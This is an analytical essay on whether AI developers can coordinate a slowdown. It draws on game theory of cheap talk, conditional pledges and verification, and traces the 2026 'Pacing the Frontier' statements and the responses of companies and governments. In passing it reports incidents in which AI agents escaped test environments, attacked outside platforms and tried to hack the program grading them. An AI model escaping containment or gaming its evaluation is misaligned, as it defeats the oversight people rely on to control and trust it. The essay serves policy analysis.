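People with doubts may also hide them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, and then lose its support very quickly. In *Now out of Never*, he applies this to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, where people had hidden their views so well that they "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed.

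Suppose ten employees of an AI company all want it to slow down. One will say so even if nobody else does. Two will speak once two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on, up to nine. The first speaks and nobody follows. But if one of the two who needed two colleagues now needs only one, she speaks second, the other speaks third, and each new speaker prompts the next until all ten have spoken. An outsider would see the company go from near silence to unanimity, although only one employee had become more willing to speak.

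Kuran adds that such a revolution looks inevitable in hindsight. The same could happen with AI, whether developers keep racing or suddenly stop.

His theory only partly fits the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, in which AI employees asked for ways to slow development. According to a copy of the list saved on the evening it appeared (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of its 1,134 signatories withheld their names. That is nearly a quarter, though some may just have wanted privacy. But both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing. By the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later, the total had risen 17% to 1,324. That is far from a sudden surge, though a cascade could have happened while the organisers were collecting the first thousand names.

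### When is a promise informative?

A company that publicly promises to hold back may be lying. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that such promises may carry no information even in a stag hunt, where both sides would like to keep them.

In his example, each side gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. A side that races alone gets 8, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Alder therefore wants Birch to hold back whatever Alder itself plans to do, because it will get 9 instead of 0 if it holds back and 8 instead of 7 if it races. Alder would promise restraint either way, so Birch learns nothing from the promise.

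The objection doesn't apply if a racer is indifferent to what its rival does. In *The Manhattan Trap*'s example, the American government gets a payoff of 0.9 from racing whether or not China races, so it would have no reason to lie about its plans. But AI companies compete for customers, and one that intends to race would nearly always like its rivals to slow down.

Experiments support Aumann only in part. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let players make nonbinding announcements of their intentions before playing. One of their games had a safe choice that always paid 800 points, while the cooperative choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that almost no pairs cooperated in this game without messages, 53% did when one player could send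 a message, and 90% did when both could. He thinks the messages worked by reassuring players about each other, which would explain why cooperation was more common when both could send them.

A player who made the safe choice in that game earned the same whatever the other player did. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, repeated the game with students in Manchester and then changed the payoffs so that Aumann's objection applied. Players promised to cooperate about as often as before, but they broke their promises much more often. When both players had promised, over 96% of choices were cooperative in the original game, compared with fewer than half in the new one.

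*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reports the opposite result from Barcelona, where Aumann's objection also applied to the payoffs. One player in each pair sent a written message, and 94% of those who promised to cooperate did so.

| Experiment | Does Aumann's objection apply? | Who sent messages | Both cooperated, without messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
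| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One player | 19% | 86% |

The two experiments that the objection applies to differed in their payoffs, in the number of messages and in whether players wrote on paper or typed, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Charness did find that it mattered whether the sender chose an action before writing the message. In sessions where the sender had to choose first, and everybody knew it, a promise to cooperate led to mutual cooperation only 46% of the time, and behaviour varied so much between groups that Charness couldn't distinguish it statistically from play without messages. A developer that speaks of restraint after ordering its chips for the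 next two years is in much the same position as those senders.

Talk did little in a prisoner's dilemma. Charness's senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, and 90% of all choices were to defect.

Talk can also do harm when people only partly believe it. In Clark and colleagues' game with the changed payoffs, messages raised the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated from 27% to 47%. If AI companies behaved the same way, careful developers would more often fall behind rivals they had trusted.

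A public suggestion can help even when nobody promises anything. In an experiment that Crawford describes, van Huyck and two colleagues publicly suggested one of several equally good equilibria, and coordination rose from 40% to 98%. When they suggested an unfair or inefficient equilibrium, coordination was 25% or less. The players had no reason to distrust each other and only needed to know which equilibrium to choose, so they had an easier task than AI developers do. Still, a proposal to slow down will probably work better if it doesn't obviously favour the company that is ahead.

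### Talk before an arms race

In the model by Baliga and Sjöström, where a few determined racers can frighten everyone else into racing, talk can stop the cascade in an odd way. In the earlier example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being left behind costs 1.2, and only 1% of sides are determined to race. If both sides announce at the same moment whether they are a "dove" or a "hawk", there is an equilibrium in which they behave as follows.

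| Type of side | Cost of racing | Share of sides | Announces | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.153 | 15.3% | Dove | Races |
| Fairly tough | 0.153 to 0.205 | 5.2% | Hawk | Holds back if the rival is also a hawk, otherwise races |
| Normal | Above 0.205 | 79.5% | Dove | Holds back if the rival is also a dove, otherwise races |

The toughest sides lie and claim to be doves, because they want their rivals to hold back. Fairly tough sides care more about matching their rival, so they admit to being hawks, which lets them predict exactly what the rival will do. Two sides that both admit to being hawks can trust each other, because a side determined to race would have claimed to be a dove.

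When both sides say "dove", they know that neither is fairly tough, and this gap between normal and very tough stops the cascade. A normal side then sees only a 16% chance that its rival will race, which is low enough that it holds back. Both sides hold back 63% of the time, whereas without talk they never do. But 24% of the time, a normal side trusts a very tough rival and falls behind.

This arrangement can't work if determined racers are too common. In this example the limit is about 8%, so it would fail in the earlier case where they made up 10%. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody believes any announcement and everybody races, so whether talk helps depends partly on whether people expect it to.

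Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the types with historical examples. Britain sincerely tried to avoid a naval race with Germany in 1912, and Germany responded by acting as a hawk. In 1935 Hitler acted like a very tough side posing as a dove when he agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's without intending to keep his word. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that talk reduced arming, even when the payoffs made an arms race the only equilibrium without talk.

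### Paying, checking and "we will if they will"

A company can make a promise more believable by sacrificing something when it makes the promise. In Aumann's game, suppose Alder publicly gives up something worth 1.5 when it promises to hold back. If it then raced while Birch held back, it would end up with 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, less than the 7 it could have had by racing without the sacrifice. If both companies hold back, Alder gets 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. So only a company that means to hold back has a reason to make the sacrifice. Any sacrifice worth between 1 and 2 would work.

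Suppose two AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Requiring a sacrifice from any company that promises to hold back cannot deter liars without also deterring honest companies. Compared with a mutual race, a liar gains 3 if its promise is believed and an honest company gains only 2, so the liar would give up more to be believed.

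Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilising an army signals resolve in two ways. The state has to pay for it whatever happens, and being readier to fight makes it harder to back down. A developer could signal restraint in the same two ways. If it leased half its chips to hospitals for a year, it would lose research time immediately and find it difficult to start racing again.

Inspections let a developer check what its rival does, so it depends less on the rival's honesty. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Inspections would be most useful against the very tough sides in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because those sides say the same thing as everyone else until they act.

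A conditional pledge takes the form "we will if they will". Suppose Alder and Birch can sign a binding pledge to hold back that takes effect only if both sign. With the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a company that signs gets 3 if the other signs and 1 if it doesn't, since both then race. A company that refuses gets 1 either way. A company that signs can't end up holding back alone, so signing is never worse than refusing, even though racing is the dominant choice without the pledge.

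Anthropic's conditional promises depend on what competitors have already done, so several careful companies with such promises could wait for one another indefinitely. A pledge that takes effect only when competitors sign it too avoids this, because companies give up nothing by signing until everyone has signed.

The pledge has to be binding, or at least easy to check, because otherwise a company determined to race can sign it too. If the pledge takes effect only once every company has signed, the least willing one has a veto. It could instead take effect once companies with, say, 80% of frontier computing power had signed, but the signatories would then have to accept the risk from the other 20%.

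### What the open letters made public

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Each of them then knew that the others had considered the danger. But signing committed them to nothing, and a company could agree with the statement and still race. They learned something about how the others saw the payoffs but little about what the others would do.

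The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Meghan Markle, but not the heads of the leading AI companies. Such a mixed list could show voters that people who agree on little else shared their worry, but it gave developers no new reason to expect restraint from one another.

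*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from employees of AI companies. The first 1,171 to sign included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior researchers at Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

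John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination mechanisms. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. His reason is good but limited. After July 2026, a senior researcher at one of these companies could hardly doubt that some people at the others wanted a way to slow down, or that the others had noticed the statement.

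The letter made it common knowledge that many people want the option of slowing down. Nobody had said when they would use that option, or what their company would do if a rival slowed down. Most signatories worked for American companies, so Chinese developers' intentions were as unclear as before. The AI Daily Brief lists critics' complaints that the letter was naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The second complaint is weaker than it sounds, because someone can sincerely want everyone to stop and still have good reason not to stop alone.

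Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the pressure to race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Four people could meet around one table, where each would know what the others had heard, so the email game shouldn't be much of an obstacle, though they would still have to decide whether to believe one another.

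### When a warning backfires

A public warning informs rivals of a technology's potential rewards as well as its dangers. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz takes the letter as unmistakable evidence that many employees expect this soon and are terrified. But a government that had doubted the technology could read the same sentence and decide to build its own. Georgy Flerov drew a similar conclusion in 1942 from only the silence of American physicists.

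A warning can also convince companies that their rivals won't slow down. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He meant this as a reason to coordinate, but a competitor could take it as confirmation that OpenAI will keep going.

Suppose Alder has a tipping probability of 50% and thinks there is a 40% chance that Birch will race, so it holds back. Then it reads a warning that makes it more afraid of AI. This raises its tipping probability to 67%, which should make it more patient. But the warning also persuades Alder that there is a 75% chance Birch will race. That is above its new tipping probability, so Alder races even though it is more afraid of AI than before.

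Hostile statements can be easier to believe than friendly ones. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) notes that states often respond to signs of hostility by arming, finding allies or striking first, and finds that statements alone can change what adversaries think of each other's intentions. A government that announces it will win the AI race gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Because the announcement carries that risk, rivals may assume the government means it.

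Even someone with no power to decide can set off a spiral. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a later paper by Baliga and Sjöström, models an extremist who knows what one country's leader is like and makes a public statement. If each side wants to be aggressive when the other is, a hawkish statement can push both into conflict, even though both leaders know what the extremist wants. If aggression makes the other side back down, hawkish statements have no effect, but a peace rally leads the protesters' own government to give way and makes its rival bolder. Khan tested whether hawkish advice from a third party provokes conflict and found no statistically significant effect, so the danger may be smaller than the theory suggests.

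The wording of a warning could reduce the risk. An executive whose company would stop if the others did might say "nobody will stop alone," which gives rivals a reason to race. If the executive instead says "we will stop if the others do," rivals who believe it have a reason to ask about terms.

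## Did the developers' calls to slow down in 2026 change anything?

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four of the biggest AI laboratories said that AI development should slow down. One of them was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in January had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". If talk of inevitability helps to drive the race, dropping that talk should make some difference. The three months that followed are the closest available test of this.

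### Nine hours in September

Amodei began the day by publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could happen too fast for anyone to understand and control the results.

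His second reason was an accident at OpenAI. During a test that summer, a swarm of AI agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet. He asked every frontier company to act as if the accident had happened to it.

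He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

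Pacing, he stressed, did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Berkowitz (2026) recorded the replies to the essay in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

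These replies showed every developer that the others favoured pacing, but not how much any of them meant to slow down. Two months later, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) described a "fragile consensus" for an idea that could not yet be carried out because "no one knows what that means".

Amodei's essay also can't have caused OpenAI's first slowdown, which came before it. On August 18 OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the hacking ability that the company's safety rules call "Critical". On September 9, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that the company's chief scientist,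 Jakub Pachocki, thought laboratories might need to slow down. By September 11 Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, so the next day he was agreeing with something he had already been considering. The same accidents probably influenced both men, rather than one developer's example influencing the other.

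### Washington and Beijing object

David Sacks, who had recently left the Trump administration, spent that Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

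President Trump shared the worry about China. On September 29 he met the companies' leaders at the White House, where six firms signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump backed more data centres at the same time (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. But even if the same terms became binding, companies could meet them by checking their work without slowing down.

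China dismissed the call for pacing as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei's essay made that objection easy to raise, because he promised that the United States could pace itself without losing its lead and wrote that democracies could slow down only as far as that lead allowed. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan for America to go just fast enough to stay ahead.

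Developers who are ahead can delay their work only by the length of their lead before rivals catch up. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead and Chinese developers keep up a steady pace. If the Americans drop to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and after two years the two sides are level. By then the Americans have made one year's progress in two, a delay of twelve months. Stopping completely for a year would produce the same delay. The Americans could delay longer without falling behind only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because Chinese developers had less American work to copy.

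Amodei's ceiling therefore rests on an assumption about what China would do. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes testing that assumption. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. However, each month spent waiting for an answer would use up a month of the US lead.

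The American and Chinese governments did begin to talk. Before a dialogue on AI planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged them to share their fears of losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the pace of AI development, though it expected no treaty. The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either side from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack, the kind of false alarm that worried Schelling, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

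### Promises and ways of checking them

By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That objection is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, evaluators may be enough without penalties, but only if every company has them. OpenAI learns something from the evaluators inside Anthropic, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI until OpenAI lets in evaluators too.

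On November 30, Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic would start with its own 14-day wait. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January.

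OpenAI made a different proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

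OpenAI suggested defining a limit on AI capabilities in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If a model typically gives a one-in-eight chance to the word that comes next, its perplexity is eight, and better models have lower scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a cap on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A company could then keep improving its models at tasks without improving their predictions of text.

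In *Pacing the Frontier* in July, the developers' employees had only asked for help developing tools to control the pace. By December two of the fiercest competitors were arguing in public about what such a tool should measure, and one had shown the other its numbers. That is progress towards an agreement, though neither company had accepted a limit.

Congress had not passed a law to slow AI development either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities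 grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks it | Does it limit the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal and outside auditors, company boards | No |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic | The evaluators themselves | No, but they can check promises that do |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators | Slightly |
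| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposed | Nobody yet | Yes, if the laboratories agree on them |
| US-China hotline | Being set up | The two governments | No |
| Bills in Congress | None is law | A new federal regulator | Possibly, most directly in the SAFE AI Act |

### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI slowed down most visibly. On September 20 an agent working on a search task got past a weak filter in its sealed test environment and reached a public chatbot outside. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), published in a Beijing business newspaper, adds that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within fifteen minutes and that people were reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and permanently abandoned the training run involved, but kept ChatGPT running for the public. The pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's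 *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause ended on October 1, and frontier training has since run without live internet access.

On September 28, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

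OpenAI took these steps alone, although one of its researchers had written in July that no company was willing to do so. Karnofsky had predicted that companies just behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, but Anthropic, at least, gave no visible sign of doing this. According to the Beijing report, Anthropic had accidents of its own over the summer, after which it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training that it considered inessential. But OpenAI paused for only eleven days, which is too short for a rival to gain much, and it did so to repair a fault. The pause is therefore little evidence of what rivals would do if OpenAI stopped for a year.

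Companies kept releasing new models. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model did 41.3% of a set of real freelance jobs at least as well as a human professional. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched about two months earlier, did about 21%. By November OpenAI had also moved on to GPT-6.2. A slowdown would have been hard to see from releases alone, but releases lag behind development, and companies probably did much of the work on the autumn's models before September.

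Lifland's group used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effects of the promised measures. If a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but even if they are several times too low, Anthropic's own steps would add weeks or a few months, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

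Spending is harder to judge over three months, because companies plan data centres years ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a forecast that AI investment would reach as much as 2.5% of America's GDP in 2027. Neither Amodei's waiting period nor OpenAI's capability limits would cap that investment. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, so much of the progress would continue even under a freeze on new chips.

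Nobody can observe how fast the laboratories would have gone if their leaders had said nothing. OpenAI might have paused in September anyway, as it had in August. The lack of a clear slowdown is also ambiguous. Beliefs may never have mattered much, or the beliefs that matter, those about what rivals will do, may have hardly changed. It may also be too early to see an effect, since Anthropic's delayed pretraining run was not due to begin until January.

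### From "cannot be slowed" to "cannot be stopped"

Amodei narrowed the inevitability claim but didn't give it up. In January he ruled out both stopping AI and substantially slowing it. By November he thought slowing it was necessary, but he still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

The change was also smaller than it sounds. In January he already wanted democracies to use part of their lead to build more carefully, and in September he said the same lead limited how much they could slow down. He had mostly changed his view of companies in democracies. By autumn he was proposing that they slow down together, which he had earlier treated as pointless.

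After calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", Amodei gives three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. These are reasons to think a pause undesirable, but they don't show that it is infeasible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks his own company is able to stop. He must therefore mean that it is infeasible to get everyone else to stop, which is a forecast about rivals that could help to bring about what it predicts.

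OpenAI's leaders changed their language more. In 2023 they had described superintelligence as "inherently part of the technological path we are on". In November 2026 they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They were now treating superintelligence as something people could decline to build, yet they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In 2023 they had already suggested yearly limits on the growth of capabilities, so the proposal was partly a return to a position that OpenAI had stopped emphasising by 2025, when it was asking the US government for help against China.

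Connor Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a "collective fatalism" behind the choice to pace development rather than pause it. He says the industry believes that if people can invent the technology, somebody eventually will, so an indefinite pause is impractical. But the belief that somebody will eventually invent it only counts against a permanent pause, and is compatible with one that lasts ten years.

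### Danger, rivals or money?

The leaders say they acted because they had seen new evidence of danger, and the order of events supports this. OpenAI's pauses followed its accidents within weeks or days. Amodei also met a standard he had set in January, when he said that stronger evidence could one day justify stronger action. He now argues that the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have been wasted, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a developer that becomes more afraid of losing control can become more willing to slow down without trusting its rivals any more.

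There is less evidence that the leaders had come to trust their rivals. In setting his limit on pacing, Amodei assumes that Chinese projects will continue at full speed. On September 15, three days after the American companies' public agreement, Martin still saw a prisoner's dilemma among them, with each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs", supported by government, and promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon". The call for government support suggests that OpenAI did not yet feel sure of its rivals.

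Commercial interest could explain some of the timing. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, and Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers. Politics mattered too. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

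Other evidence does not fit that explanation well. AI shares fell after the September announcements, and OpenAI postponed a sale of its own shares that could have valued it at more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic's shares, however, rose about 8% in early trading on November 30, when it announced its 14-day waiting period. Investors apparently did not expect the wait to do the company much harm, but the rise may have had other causes, such as the news that day that OpenAI wanted limits.

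All three explanations predict roughly what happened in those months, because the accidents, the public agreement and the political pressure came at the same time. Their predictions would differ if a rival released a much stronger model when there had been no recent accident and no election was near. A developer worried mainly about the danger should then keep its promises, while one responding mainly to public pressure would be tempted to drop them.

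### Calling for rules while racing

Karpf argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He thinks Amodei is right about the danger, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead that autumn. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. On the sale of shares, however, OpenAI sacrificed more than Anthropic did.

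There is a better answer to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want one weak federal law to replace stricter state ones, and some protection from lawsuits. OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules in 2025. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes both positions with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also supports three bills on export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His support for these bills fits both his fears and his interests, so it is weak evidence of either.

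Mowshowitz himself objects to Anthropic's "Race to the Top", its strategy of leading the industry and setting an example that others copy. He says Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, and that its competitors copy the racing as well as the safety. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives a company more influence but "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence. The case for staying in front then depends on how much influence it would lose, which nobody has measured.

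Lifland objects that the whole plan is too small. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so can't be done without an international agreement. Amodei seems to believe that careful companies under good domestic laws could achieve most of that reduction in risk. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and better information about China wouldn't settle that.

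Sacks had also dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and to a small extent they did. Anthropic's wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to impose one of two or three months. A critic could call Anthropic's wait a token gesture. Amodei could reply that Anthropic can wait two weeks by itself, but can wait two or three months only if everyone else has to as well. If so, the difference is a rare public measure of how much longer a developer says it would wait if its competitors had to wait too.
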